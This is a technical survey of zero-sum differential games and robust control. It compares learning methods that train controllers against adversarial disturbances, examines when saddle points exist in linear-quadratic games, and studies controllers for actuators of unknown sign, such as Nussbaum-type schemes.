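| EscapeFromZero | The protagonist drives a point away from the origin against a weakening disturbance | −0.5 |
| GetIntoCircle | The protagonist moves a point vertically towards the origin, the disturbance moves it horizontally away | 0 |
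| GetIntoSquare | A similar contest in which the point also circles the origin | 1 |
| HomicidalChauffeur | A fast car with a limited turning rate chases a pedestrian | – |
| Interception | A sluggish pursuer chases a more agile target | at least 1.5 |
| InvertedPendulum | The disturbance pushes the tip of the pole | – |
| Swimmer | The disturbance pushes the tail | – |
| HalfCheetah | The disturbance controls one of the robot's six joints | – |

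The disturbance's strength falls from 2 to 0 over two time units, while the protagonist's stays at 1. The disturbance can hold the point at the origin for the first unit. Over the second, the protagonist's advantage grows from 0 to 1, and it moves the point a distance of 0.5. The cost is minus that distance, so the first value is −0.5.

The first of six baselines trained two ordinary DQN-type learners simultaneously and independently. The second used the alternating procedure from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, with the players taking turns every 1,000 steps. MADDPG gives each player a critic that takes both players' actions as input. NashDQN uses one Q-function for both players but solves for mixed strategies in each state. MADQN gives each player its own Q-function, one for each Bellman equation, and CounterDQN lets the disturbance see the protagonist's command. Each method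 had 50,000 time steps in total.

To score a trained protagonist, Plaksin and Kalev froze its policy, trained new disturbances against it using six standard algorithms with various settings, and recorded the highest cost that any of them reached. They tested the trained disturbances in the same way and repeated everything five times. The difference between the two results measures how exploitable the pair is. If the newly trained opponents were perfect, this difference could not be smaller than the game's gap, but weak opponents make a policy look safer than it is.

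Plaksin and Kalev plot the scores as bars and give no numerical table. IDQN and DIDQN did best in all eight games. They scored about the same except on InvertedPendulum, where DIDQN was clearly better. MADQN generally came next. CounterDQN did worse than MADQN in all but two games, and MADDPG was satisfactory in two games but varied widely between runs in others. The independent learners, the alternating procedure and NashDQN did worst. Plaksin and Kalev attribute the poor results of the independent learners and the alternating procedure to overfitting, since an agent that trains against one opponent loses the ability to resist others. They attribute NashDQN's poor results to its random policies, which are designed to score well on average rather than to guarantee a score.

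The comparison between MADQN and IDQN is the most useful, because the two algorithms differ mainly in whether the players share a Q-function. The result for the alternating procedure is weaker evidence, because the procedure used PPO with the software library's standard settings, and PPO usually needs far more data than 50,000 steps.

The theorem also explains less of this success than it seems to. Its smoothness assumption fails in EscapeFromZero and GetIntoCircle because the value function has kinks, and in GetIntoCircle there is a kink at the initial state. The time steps were coarse, with only 10 to 20 per run. In at least seven of the games, the equations separate the two controls, so the experiments provide no evidence about games in which Isaacs' condition fails.

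### What a shared Q-function loses without Isaacs' condition

Plaksin and Kalev's counterexample is dx/dt = cos(u + v) over one unit of time, which is the angle game with the sign of v reversed. The two Q-functions differ by 2(1 − t − h), twice the time left after the current step, so no single function can be close to both, however small h is.

IDQN would still produce an estimate. In the squared-difference game with cost x(T), the min-max adds h per step and the max-min adds nothing, so the averaged target adds h/2. A perfectly trained network would therefore estimate the cost at T/2, as if the players took turns at choosing second. But the lowest cost the protagonist can guarantee is T. Suppose it could avoid this game by accepting a fixed cost of 0.7T. A protagonist relying on IDQN would decline, because the estimate of T/2 is lower, and would then face a worst case of at least T.

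DIDQN also can't represent a product such as uv, because its output is a sum of two separate parts. If both players choose uniformly from ranges centred on zero, the best fit such a sum can give to uv is zero, so the network learns nothing about how the commands interact.

For such games, Plaksin and Kalev recommend MADQN, whose protagonist learns only from the min-max equation and so aims for the upper value. They didn't test this advice on a game where Isaacs' condition fails. MADQN also lacks the shared function that made training more stable in their experiments.

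### How a grid of actions can create a gap

DQN-type algorithms choose from a finite list of actions, and this restriction can make Isaacs' condition fail. Suppose the Hamiltonian contains the term uv, where the protagonist's control u and the disturbance's control v both lie in [−1, 1]. Either player can make the term zero by choosing 0, so its min-max and max-min are both 0. If the lists contain only −1 and 1, as in the example of Fleming and Hernández-Hernández, the min-max is 1 and the max-min is −1. For dx/dt = uv with cost x(T), replacing the intervals with these lists increases the gap between the upper and lower values from 0 to 2T, and shorter time steps don't reduce it.

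A finer list does not always remove the gap. Eleven equally spaced values from −1 to 1 include zero, so the gap disappears. With ten values, zero is missing, the smallest available commands have magnitude 1/9, and the gap is 2T/9. Plaksin and Kalev used ten values for each player on InvertedPendulum, which was harmless because the controls there enter separately.

A safe list of controls must leave both the min-max and the max-min of the Hamiltonian unchanged. If the controls are separate, any finite lists preserve Isaacs' condition, but a poor list can still change the value. In EscapeFromZero, for example, the algorithms could choose only ten thrust directions. When the best direction falls midway between two of them, the protagonist loses about 5% of its effective thrust.

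Another remedy is to let the players mix over the finite lists. *Approximating the Value of Zero-Sum Differential Games with Linear Payoffs and Dynamics* (2023) replaces the min-max problem at each grid point with the value of a matrix game, which is much easier to compute, and proves that the result converges to the viscosity solution as the discretisation becomes finer. For the product uv with the list −1 and 1, the matrix game has value 0, as does the original game with intervals.

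Plaksin and Kalev object that a mixed strategy guarantees a result only on average, which may not be good enough for an expensive or dangerous machine. This matters most when the steps are long, because the randomness averages out over many short ones. In the uv game, the protagonist can choose −1 or 1 by a fair coin toss in each step while the disturbance always pushes at full strength. For T = 3 and h = 0.2, the step used in most of their games, x(T) then still has a standard deviation of 0.77.

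### Policy iteration on the Isaacs equation

A solver can also work with the continuous-time equation directly and avoid lists of actions. Yang, Gim and Kim (2026), in *Solving nonconvex Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equations with PINN-based policy iteration*, do this for games in which random noise also moves the state. They alternate between two stages:

1. With both players' feedback policies fixed, they compute the expected cost from every time and state. This cost solves a linear differential equation. A neural network approximates it by minimising the error in the equation at randomly chosen points, a technique known as a physics-informed neural network, or PINN.
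2. They take the gradient p of that cost and update both policies. At each time and state, they find the protagonist's best reply to every possible v, choose the v that gives the highest Hamiltonian after that reply, and let the protagonist use its reply to this v.

When the players alternate best responses, each responds to a policy the other is about to change. The nested update instead solves the game at the current instant for both players at once, provided that game has a saddle point.

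Yang and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the control sets are convex and compact, and that the Hamiltonian is strongly convex in u and strongly concave in v for every time, state and gradient p. Strong convexity means that the curvature never falls below some positive number. Every state then has exactly one saddle point, which moves by at most a fixed multiple of any change in p. The dynamics must therefore be affine in each player's control, and the curvature must come from the running cost, for example u² − v².

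The nested update computes a max-min, so without a saddle point it would solve the wrong problem for the protagonist. In the squared-difference game with cost x(T), every v attains the max-min of 0, so the update might select v = 1 and the reply u = 1. If the disturbance then switched to −1 while u stayed at 1, the cost would rise to 4T. The paper's definitions also depend on Isaacs' condition, which makes the upper and lower values equal. Yang and colleagues let the disturbance react to the protagonist's control, which defines the upper value, but pair this definition with the max-min Hamiltonian, which belongs to the lower value.

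"Nonconvex" in the title refers to a different property, the shape of the optimised Hamiltonian as a function of the gradient p. In one of the paper's test games, the Hamiltonian contains −2.5|p|² + 0.1|p| for small p, which is neither convex nor concave. This shape makes the equation harder to solve but does not affect which player should choose first.

Their convergence theorem also requires noise in every direction and bounded, sufficiently smooth data. If the network solved each linear equation exactly, the mean-square error of the value after n rounds would be at most a constant times (1/√2)ⁿ, so the bound halves every two rounds. A second theorem adds to this bound a term proportional to the network's largest equation error in any round so far. As the noise weakens, the constants grow exponentially in T/λ, where T is the length of the run and λ is the smallest noise variance per unit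 time in any direction. In most of their tests, λ is about 0.01, so T/λ is about 50 even for a run of half a time unit. The theorems do not cover games without noise.

In the first test, a robot crosses a plane to a target, avoiding a moving obstacle, while a weaker disturbance pushes it. The relative errors in the value were around 0.1% or lower, measured against a conventional grid solution. The second test is a game with one leader and several pairs of followers. Yang and colleagues compared their method with direct training, in which the network minimises the error in the full Isaacs equation without fixing the policies first. The relative errors at the start of the game, averaged over five random seeds, were:

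| State dimensions | Policy iteration | Direct training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.07% | 1.43% |
| 5 | 1.61% | 1.71% |
| 11 | 4.80% | 6.26% |

The advantage is smaller than the abstract's claim of consistent superiority suggests. In 11 dimensions, direct training had the lower average error at three of the five later times, and the two methods tied at the final time, where both are exact by construction. Training took about 23 hours with either method. Solving an 11-dimensional game on a grid would be infeasible, but this game splits exactly into five three-dimensional games, which Yang and colleagues used to obtain a reference solution. This game is therefore easier than a typical 11-dimensional one, although the networks did not use the split.

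Neither test game satisfies the strong concavity assumption, because neither penalizes the disturbance's effort and the Hamiltonian is linear in v. In the second game it is also linear in u. Both games still have a saddle point at every state, since the controls enter the Hamiltonian in separate terms, but the optimal commands can jump when a component of the gradient changes sign. The theorem therefore does not cover the good results in these games.

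The errors are also for the value function, while the commands depend on its gradient. Unlike Plaksin and Kalev, Yang and colleagues did not train new disturbances against the finished policies, so the worst-case cost of those policies is unknown. A robot would also have to apply these policies in time steps, which would add the loss from sampling to the solver's error.

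## Linear systems with quadratic cost: where the saddle point appears and disappears

Engineers often model a machine near its operating point with linear equations and a quadratic cost. The two-player version is called a linear-quadratic game, and its simplest cases can be worked out by hand. The disturbance usually has no limit on its strength, but it incurs a penalty whenever it acts, and the weight of that penalty determines whether a saddle point exists.

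Take a single step with state x, control u and disturbance w, all ordinary numbers:

x' = x + u + w, J = x'² + u² − γ²w².

The protagonist acts to bring the state close to zero with little effort. The disturbance acts against both aims, with a penalty of γ² for each unit of w².

### Three ranges of the price

The coefficient of u² in J is 2, so the cost is convex in u at every price. The coefficient of w² is 1 − γ², so the cost is strictly concave in w only if γ² > 1. In that case there is exactly one saddle point, where both slopes are zero. This gives u = −x' and w = x'/γ², so x' = x/(2 − 1/γ²), and the value is

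V = x²/(2 − 1/γ²).

Now let γ² lie between 0.5 and 1. If the disturbance commits first, the protagonist replies with u = −(x + w)/2, and the cost is (x + w)²/2 − γ²w². This is still concave in w, with its maximum at w = x/(2γ² − 1), so the lower value is again x²/(2 − 1/γ²), or 1.5x² at γ² = 0.75. If the protagonist commits first, a large w adds about w² to the cost, while the penalty on the disturbance subtracts only γ²w². The disturbance can therefore raise the cost without limit, whatever u is, and the upper value is infinite.

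Below γ² = 0.5, the disturbance can raise the cost without limit by pushing harder, even when the protagonist chooses u after seeing w, so the upper and lower values are both infinite. At γ² = 1 the saddle point still exists. The protagonist plays u = −x, which gives a cost of x² for every w, and the disturbance plays w = x.

### The false equilibrium

The formula for V does not show that the saddle point has disappeared. At γ² = 0.75, the derivatives of the cost with respect to u and w are both zero at u = −1.5x and w = 2x, where the cost is 1.5x². The disturbance can guarantee at least this cost by playing w = 2x, but the protagonist's choice of u = −1.5x puts no upper limit on the cost. Against that choice, w = 2x minimizes the cost, and w = 12x raises it to 26.5x². To rule out a false equilibrium like this, a designer has to check the second derivative in w as well as the first derivatives.

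Gradient training can also converge to the false equilibrium. For every γ² above 0.5, if both players follow their gradients with equal, sufficiently small steps, they converge to the point where both gradients are zero. At γ² = 0.75, the protagonist's adjustments keep both players there, even though the disturbance could gain by moving in either direction. The disturbance moves away only if it learns more than eight times as fast as the protagonist.

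Randomising makes the lower value infinite as well. Suppose the disturbance chooses w = m or w = −m with equal probability. The expected cost is

(x + u)² + u² + (1 − γ²)m²,

and the first two terms add up to at least x²/2. For any γ² below 1, the disturbance can make the last term as large as it likes by increasing m. The finite lower value of 1.5x² therefore depends on the protagonist knowing the push before it replies. Since J is convex in u, the protagonist gains nothing by randomising in return.

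### A saddle point that alternating best responses miss

Above γ² = 1 the game has a saddle point, but alternating best responses may still move away from it. The disturbance's best response is w = (x + u)/(γ² − 1), and the protagonist's is u = −(x + w)/2. One round therefore multiplies the distance of u from its saddle-point value by

−1/(2(γ² − 1)).

The procedure converges if γ² > 1.5. At exactly 1.5 it cycles, and between 1 and 1.5 it diverges from every start except the saddle point itself. At γ² = 1.2 the factor is −2.5. With x = 1, the saddle point is u = −0.857 and w = 0.714, with a value of 0.857. Starting nearby, at u = −1, the players move as follows:

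| Round | Disturbance's reply w | Cost | Protagonist's reply u | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.75 | −1.75 | −1.38 |
| 3 | −3.75 | 6.44 | 1.375 | −13.09 |
| 4 | 11.875 | 35.73 | −6.44 | −86.34 |

The cost swings ever more widely although the gap is zero, which the swing bound allows because it sets only a minimum.

The procedure does converge at γ² = 1.2 if the protagonist moves less than 4/7 of the way from its old action to its new best response. Moving 2/7 of the way reaches the saddle point in one round. The protagonist can also minimise its worst-case cost directly. At γ² = 1.2 this cost is 6(x + u)² + u², a convex function that ordinary gradient descent can easily minimise.

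### Many steps and the attenuation threshold

Now let the run last N steps, and add up x'² + u² − γ²w² over all of them. Working backwards from the end, each step is a one-step game with cost Mx'² + u² − γ²w², where M is the weight on the next state, including its effect on later costs. In the last step M = 1. The same algebra as before gives the weight for the step before it:

M_new = 1 + M/(1 + M(1 − 1/γ²)).

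This is a Riccati recursion, the standard tool for linear-quadratic problems. The cost of a step is strictly concave in w only if γ² > M, which has to be checked at every step. Because M grows as the recursion moves back in time, the first step sets the strictest condition. A value of γ² large enough for a short run can therefore be too small for a long one.

The condition changes if the protagonist sees the current disturbance before choosing its command, for example because an aircraft carries a gust sensor. Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard treat this case in their book on H∞ control (pronounced "H-infinity"), which derives robust controllers from games of this kind. The protagonist now moves second in each step, and the condition weakens to γ² > M/(1 + M). The recursion stays the same. For the game above, the lowest prices that keep the guaranteed cost finite are:

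| Steps | Protagonist does not see w | Protagonist sees w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.707 | 0.724 |
| 3 | 1.928 | 0.835 |
| No limit | 2 | 1 |

The two columns are the thresholds for the upper and the lower value. Between them the gap is infinite.

These thresholds also measure how well a controller can suppress disturbances. If the run starts at x = 0 and the protagonist can guarantee a total cost of at most zero, then the sum of x² + u² is at most γ² times the sum of w², whatever the disturbance does. The smallest γ that allows this guarantee is the attenuation threshold, γ\*. The goal of H∞ control is to find a controller that reaches this threshold or comes close to it.

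In the example with no time limit, γ\*² = 2. The policy u = −x reaches this level because each disturbance w produces a next state of w and a command of −w, which together cost 2w². The best policy without a disturbance is about u = −0.618x, but a long, steady disturbance can raise its ratio of cost to squared disturbance to 3.62.

These ratios also show that alternating best responses can fail even when a saddle point exists. At γ² = 2.5 the game has a saddle point, but if training starts with u = −0.618x, the disturbance has no best response because it can raise the cost without limit. The cost stays bounded only for starting policies u = −kx with k between about 0.82 and 1.07.

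*On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) reports a related failure in linear-quadratic systems, where greedily alternating the two agents' updates can easily destabilise the system. The one-step chase above shows how this could happen. Its third round ends with u = 1.375x, and using this policy at every step would multiply the state by 2.375 each time, even with no disturbance.

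Nesting the updates is safer. In *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) propose three projected nested-gradient methods and prove that they converge to the equilibrium. The error shrinks geometrically once the policies are close to the equilibrium.

### A budget instead of a price

A penalty on the disturbance often replaces a limit on its total energy, although the limit is easier to interpret physically. *On the Regret of H∞ Control* (2022) describes earlier work showing that, for nonzero initial states, the game with the limit has a pure saddle point if the disturbance in the penalized game uses exactly the energy the limit allows.

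The one-step game shows why the initial state matters. Suppose the disturbance is bounded by |w| ≤ b instead of penalized in the cost, so that the cost is x'² + u². If |x| ≥ b, there is a pure saddle point. The disturbance pushes the state away from zero with magnitude b, and the protagonist plays u = −(x + w)/2. The value is (|x| + b)²/2, which is 8 when x = 3 and b = 1.

If |x| < b, the best pure policy is u = −x, which keeps the cost to at most x² + b². A disturbance that commits first can guarantee a cost of only (|x| + b)²/2, so the gap between the two guarantees is (b − |x|)²/2. As in the sampled game with cost x(T)², the order of moves matters only when the state is near zero.

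The penalty weight γ² connects the two games. In the penalized game, the disturbance has magnitude b when γ² = (|x| + b)/(2b). This weight is at least 1 when |x| ≥ b, which is also when the penalized game has a saddle point. When |x| < b, the weight is below 1 and the stationary point is not an equilibrium.

### Continuous time: no gap or an infinite one

In the one-step game with a price, the gap is either zero or infinite whenever the lower value is finite. Zhang, Deng and Xi (2005), in *On the Value of Two-person Zero-sum Linear Quadratic Differential Games*, prove a similar result for continuous time. Their players choose open-loop signals, which means that each fixes its control for the whole run in advance, as a function of time. The dynamics are

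dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Gv,

and the cost accumulates |u|² − |v|² plus a quadratic function of the state, with a quadratic final cost. The state costs may be positive or negative.

Zhang, Deng and Xi show that three statements are equivalent: the upper and lower values are both finite, the two values are equal, and an open-loop saddle point exists. The cost is a quadratic function of the two signals, u and v. It must be concave in v for the upper value to be finite and convex in u for the lower value to be finite. These conditions allow flat directions, which the usual Riccati argument does not cover. They therefore use an integral equation and show that any finite upper or lower value equals the same expression in its solution.

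Their example has a finite lower value but no finite upper value:

dx/dt = x + u + v, x(0) = 0, J = ∫ (u² − v² + 2x²) dt from 0 to 1.

If the disturbance commits first, the protagonist can cancel it with u = −v, which keeps the state at zero and makes the cost 0. The disturbance can guarantee a cost of at least 0 by choosing v = 0, so the lower value is 0.

If the protagonist commits first, the disturbance can apply a constant push v = c. With no control, the state becomes c(eᵗ − 1) and the total cost is about 0.516c². A different signal u changes only the terms that are linear in c or do not contain it, so the cost still grows without limit as c increases, and the upper value is infinite. For runs shorter than π/4 (about 0.785), however, the same calculation with a Riccati equation gives a value of 0 for both orders of play.

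Measuring the state removes the gap. Zhang, Deng and Xi note that the same game has a saddle point in feedback policies. With P(t) = exp(2(1 − t)) − 1, the cost can be rewritten as

J = ∫ (u + Px)² dt − ∫ (v − Px)² dt.

The feedback policy u = −Px makes the first integral zero, so no disturbance can raise the cost above 0. An open-loop signal cannot do this because it cannot respond when the state starts to move. The gap in this example therefore depends on what the protagonist can observe.

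*Two-Person Zero-Sum Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Sun, 2020) shows that when random noise enters the system, both open-loop values can be finite without an open-loop saddle point. The paper also confirms that in the deterministic case, the values are finite exactly when a saddle point exists, and that either condition implies the Riccati equation is solvable.

Conversely, a solution to the Riccati equation does not always imply that a saddle point exists. In *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, Sun and Yong (2014) allow both players' controls to affect the noise. They find that the Riccati equation can have a solution while no closed-loop saddle point exists, because the solution lacks a regularity property that the theorem requires. The equation may also have more than one solution.

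### What learning methods assume

*Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games* (Wu, Zhu and Su, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns both players' feedback gains from data when the system matrices are unknown. Earlier methods usually estimate the gains together with a critic, here a matrix that describes the value function. The new algorithm eliminates this matrix and applies Newton's method to equations that contain only the gains. For a system with ten states, one control and one disturbance, this reduces the unknowns from 75 to 20. The algorithm needs one batch of measured states, controls and disturbances.

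The convergence result assumes that γ is above γ\*, which Wu and colleagues define as the lowest level above which a stabilising saddle point exists. It also assumes that the protagonist can stabilise the system, that any unstable motion affects the cost, and that the starting policies are suitable and stabilising. The algorithm does not test whether γ exceeds γ\*, which is a practical weakness because a user who does not know the system matrices cannot calculate γ\* from them.

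Wu and colleagues warn that a solution of their equations need not be a saddle point. An example is the scalar system dx/dt = x + u + w, with running cost x² + u² − γ²w² and no time limit. Its value has the form Px², with policies u = −Px and w = Px/γ², and its threshold is γ\*² = 1. At γ² = 2 the Riccati equation has two solutions, P = 4.45 and P = −0.45. Only the first makes the state return to zero, so requiring stability selects the right solution.

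Below the threshold, a solution can meet the stability requirement and still be invalid. At γ² = 0.75 the solutions are −0.55 and −5.45, and −5.45 makes the state return to zero. But it would imply a negative value, which is impossible because the disturbance can guarantee a cost of at least zero by doing nothing. Newton's method can still converge to this solution, for example from u = 4x and w = −5.33x. From the more natural start u = −2x and w = 0, the first update makes the system unstable, which would at least alert the user.

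Even above the threshold, an infinite-horizon game must specify which policies are allowed. At γ² = 2, the disturbance's policy is w = 2.22x. If the protagonist could set u = 0, the state would grow without limit, the penalty on the disturbance would exceed the state cost, and the total cost would fall to minus infinity. The two policies therefore form a saddle point only if the protagonist must keep the system stable. *On the Value of Linear Quadratic Zero-sum Difference Games with Multiplicative Randomness* (2023) describes the same problem in discrete time, where the usual steady-state policy often achieves only the upper value and is not a saddle-point policy. The paper addresses this by restricting how fast the state may grow.

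*Reinforcement Learning Method for Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games in Infinite Horizons* (Wang, 2026) makes a more concrete assumption for systems with noise, that at least one protagonist gain stabilises the system and leaves the disturbance with a strictly concave problem. This means that some policy must have a finite worst-case cost. The algorithms start from such a gain, so the user has to find one first. In a test with two state variables, every entry of the value matrix from the model-free version was within about 4% of the model-based solution.

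Researchers who train neural network controllers often check fewer of the conditions for a saddle point. In *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, Lee and Lee (2025) train a quadrotor controller against an adversary that pushes it, and report that their method beats several standard learning methods under severe disturbances. They look for a saddle point "if exists" but do not check whether the cost is concave in the disturbance. During training, they raise the penalty on the disturbance when the estimated cost is positive and lower it when the estimated cost is negative.

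Their bound on the ratio of cost to disturbance energy applies to the trained adversary, not to every possible disturbance. In the one-step game with x = 0 and γ² = 0.75, gradient training settles at u = 0 and w = 0, where the cost is zero and the penalty on disturbance energy needs no adjustment. Yet any nonzero disturbance against this controller gives a ratio of 1, above the supposed limit of 0.75.

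## An actuator of unknown sign: a policy class without memory

In the linear games above, the disturbance could push throughout the run. Suppose instead that it makes one choice before the run begins, the direction in which the actuator works. A technician who swaps two motor leads creates this problem, since every command then turns the motor the wrong way. The controlled machine, which engineers call the plant, follows

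dx/dt = x + bu, with b = 1 or b = −1.

The protagonist doesn't know b and may only use u = −kx, with one gain k for the whole run. The state then follows dx/dt = (1 − bk)x and returns to zero only if bk > 1. This requires a gain above 1 when b = 1 and below −1 when b = −1, so each plant can be stabilised, but no gain stabilises both. Averaging two good gains, such as 2 and −2, doesn't help because it gives 0, which switches the control off and stabilises neither plant.

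### The finite game

Over an infinite run, every gain has an unlimited worst-case cost. To get finite numbers, let k lie in [−2, 2], start the run at x(0) = 1, and let the cost be x(1)². Then

J(k, b) = exp(2 − 2bk).

If the protagonist commits first, the disturbance picks the sign that makes k harmful, and the cost is exp(2 + 2|k|). The best gain is then k = 0, which applies no control and gives an upper value of e², about 7.39. If the disturbance commits first, the protagonist replies with k = 2b, and the lower value is e⁻², about 0.135.

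If the players alternate best responses starting from k = 0.5, the disturbance first picks b = −1, which gives a cost of 20.1. The protagonist then moves to k = −2, which lowers the cost to 0.135. The disturbance responds by switching to b = 1, and the cost rises to e⁶, about 403. The cost then keeps alternating between 0.135 and 403, a swing more than fifty times the size of the gap.

Mixing over gains doesn't help the protagonist, because the cost is convex in k for either sign. If the disturbance tosses a fair coin for b, the expected cost is

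½ exp(2 − 2k) + ½ exp(2 + 2k),

which is at least 7.39 for every k. The mixed value therefore equals the upper value. A protagonist that tosses a coin between the two good gains, 2 and −2, has an expected cost of about 202.

### Policy classes in separate pieces

This result depends on k = 0 being available. If a designer excludes all gains between −1 and 1 because they stabilise neither plant, the remaining class is two separate intervals, so it isn't convex. The best pure gains are then 1 and −1, each with a worst-case cost of e⁴, about 54.6. A coin toss between them lowers the guaranteed expected cost to 27.8, which is the mixed value of the restricted game. Randomising helps here only because the designer excluded k = 0, which guarantees a lower cost than the coin toss.

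The set of good gains can also be nonconvex for a single, fully known plant. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) gives an example in which the controller can measure all three states. Two gain matrices each bring the state to zero within three steps, but their average lets it grow by a factor of about 2.24 per step.

If the controller measures only some combination of the states, the stabilising gains can form separate pieces. Take a plant with three states, one input and one measured output y, and suppose the feedback u = −ky gives the characteristic polynomial

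s³ + (2 + k)s² + (2 + k)s + 2 + 7k.

The plant is stable when all the roots have negative real parts. For this cubic, that requires positive coefficients and (2 + k)² > 2 + 7k, which simplifies to (k − 1)(k − 2) > 0. The stabilising gains therefore lie between −2/7 and 1, or above 2. The gains 0.5 and 2.5 both stabilise the plant, but their average, 1.5, does not.

*On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (2019) proves that a plant with n states, one input and one output has at most ⌈n/2⌉ such pieces (n/2 rounded up). The cubic example reaches this limit. With several inputs and restrictions on which measurements each may use, the number can grow exponentially with n. *On Topological and Metrical Properties of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (2019) constructs a case with 2^⌊n/2⌋ pieces, where n/2 is rounded down.

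If only stabilising gains are allowed, a policy class like this fails the convexity requirement in Sion's theorem. *Optimizing Static Linear Feedback* (2020) notes that output feedback has no convex reparametrisation, so a change of variables can't generally make the class convex. Gradient learning with small steps also stays in the connected part of the class where it started.

Memory makes the set of stabilising controllers better connected. A full-order dynamic controller has as many internal variables as the plant has states, which can store information about past measurements. *Connectivity of the Feasible and Sublevel Sets of Dynamic Output Feedback Control* (2022) reports that the stabilising controllers of this kind form at most two connected pieces. If there are two, both contain the same input-output behaviours.

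### Testing the sign

In the unknown-sign game, memory removes almost the whole gap. The protagonist can apply k = 2 for a time of 0.01 and see whether x shrinks. If it does, b = 1 and the protagonist keeps k = 2. If x grows, the protagonist switches to k = −2.

When b = 1, the cost is the ideal 0.135. When b = −1, x grows at rate 3 during the test and shrinks at rate 1 for the remaining 0.99, so

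x(1) = exp(0.03 − 0.99) = exp(−0.96).

The cost is exp(−1.92), about 0.147, compared with 7.39 for the best fixed gain.

A shorter test brings the guarantee closer to 0.135. If the protagonist's commands still satisfy |u| ≤ 2|x|, even a policy that knows b can't do better than 0.135, so the enlarged game's upper and lower values both equal 0.135. No policy attains this value against both signs, because learning the sign takes time. The enlarged game therefore has no exact pure saddle point, although the test policy can come arbitrarily close to one.

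Alternating best responses don't find the test policy. Against a fixed b = 1, the best response is still a constant gain of 2, because a protagonist that faces only one plant has nothing to test. The cost then swings between 0.135 and 403 as before. Training against both signs together gives the protagonist a reason to test, and the test policy's expected cost is 0.141 if b is equally likely to be 1 or −1.

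### Why linear memory is not enough

The test policy is nonlinear, because its later gain depends on what it observed. Linear controllers with constant coefficients can't do the same job, however much memory they have. Such a controller has a transfer function n(s)/d(s), where n and d are polynomials. With the plant above, the characteristic polynomial is

(s − 1)d(s) + b n(s).

At s = 1 this polynomial equals b n(1), which is zero or negative for at least one sign of b. If the controller doesn't differentiate its measurements, we can scale n and d so that the polynomial is positive for large s. For that sign of b, it then has a real root at 1 or above, so one of the two plants has a motion that grows at least as fast as eᵗ, the rate without any control.

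In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) states this limit more generally for unstable linear plants whose input may have either sign. A nonlinear policy that reads only the current x fails too. To make a positive x shrink, it needs u < −x when b = 1 and u > x when b = −1, and a single command can't satisfy both. In the finite game, the policy could read the time instead of using memory, because the protagonist knows that x starts at 1 and can infer b from the time and the current x.

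Simultaneous stabilisation is the problem of finding one controller that stabilises several given plants. *A general solution to the simultaneous stabilization problem by analytic interpolation* (2024) credits Vidyasagar, Saeks and Murray with the early theory. With two linear plants, the problem reduces to whether a stable controller can stabilise a single related plant. With three, the controller's inverse must also be stable. *Solution to the Generalized Champagne Problem on Simultaneous Stabilization of Linear Systems* solves a well-known problem of this kind, which grew out of an example that Vincent Blondel and colleagues devised to show how hard the three-plant case can be.

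### Nussbaum's controller

The test policy relies on knowing that b is exactly 1 or −1. In 1983 Stephen Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise every plant dx/dt = ax + bu with a and b unknown and b not zero. Roger Nussbaum disproved this the same year. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, give a controller of Nussbaum's type:

u = N(z)x, dz/dt = x², N(z) = z² cos z.

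The variable z is the controller's memory. It rises as long as x is not zero, and as it rises, the gain N(z) alternates between positive and negative values of growing size. The controller therefore switches between the two directions and acts more strongly each time it returns to one.

To see why this works, multiply the plant equation by 2x and replace x² with dz/dt. Integrating from z = 0 gives

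x² = x(0)² + 2az + 2b ∫ N(s) ds, with the integral from 0 to z.

If z grew without limit, the average of N up to z would take arbitrarily large positive and negative values, so at some point the last term would make the right-hand side negative, whatever a and b are. The left-hand side is a square, so this is impossible. So z must level off, and Berger and colleagues show that x then tends to zero.

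The controller can produce large transients before it settles. If it starts from z = 0 in the finite game and b = −1, it drives x up to about 7.1 before bringing it back. At time 1 the squared state is about 14, nearly twice the bound that k = 0 guarantees. Brogliato (1992) calls the transients of such schemes "quite violent".

A rule that flips the sign of the gain when the state grows can settle the state faster than a Nussbaum-type controller. In a simulation in *Logic-based switching finite-time stabilization with applications in mechanical systems* (2020), the state was about 0.00004 after 6.5 seconds under such a rule and 0.01 under a Nussbaum-type controller. The two controllers also used different feedback laws, so the flipping rule may not explain the whole difference.

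An unusual actuator can remove the need for memory. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, study one whose effect is b·u·sin(ln(1 + |u|)), which reverses direction repeatedly as the command u grows. A feedback that depends only on time and the current state then stabilises the plant for either sign of b. These reversals mean the controller doesn't have to probe for the sign, but it must be free to use very large commands. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the example may seem artificial.

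### Noise, delay and a changing sign

In the finite game, suppose the protagonist's gain is always either 2 or −2 and has the wrong sign for a total time W. The state grows at rate 3 during that time and shrinks at rate 1 otherwise, so the cost is exp(8W − 2). The test policy has W = 0.01 at worst. If the measurement arrives 0.1 late, W rises to 0.11 and the cost to about 0.33. At W = 0.5 the cost is 7.39, the same as with k = 0.

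Measurement errors make the test longer. After a test of length 0.01, x is 0.99 under one sign and 1.03 under the other, so an error of just over 0.02 can hide the difference. If errors can reach 0.1, the test must last about 0.05, and the guaranteed cost rises to about 0.20. If the disturbance can also push the plant as strongly as the command does, it may hide the sign completely by cancelling each command's effect.

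A policy that tests the sign only once can fail if the sign changes later in the run. If b is −1 during the test and switches to 1 as soon as the protagonist has moved to k = −2, the gain has the wrong sign for the rest of the run and the cost is about 403. Continuous monitoring keeps the added cost small if changes are rare, since each change adds only the detection time to W. But if the disturbance can change b as fast as the protagonist changes its command, past observations become useless, and the best guaranteed cost is again 7.39.

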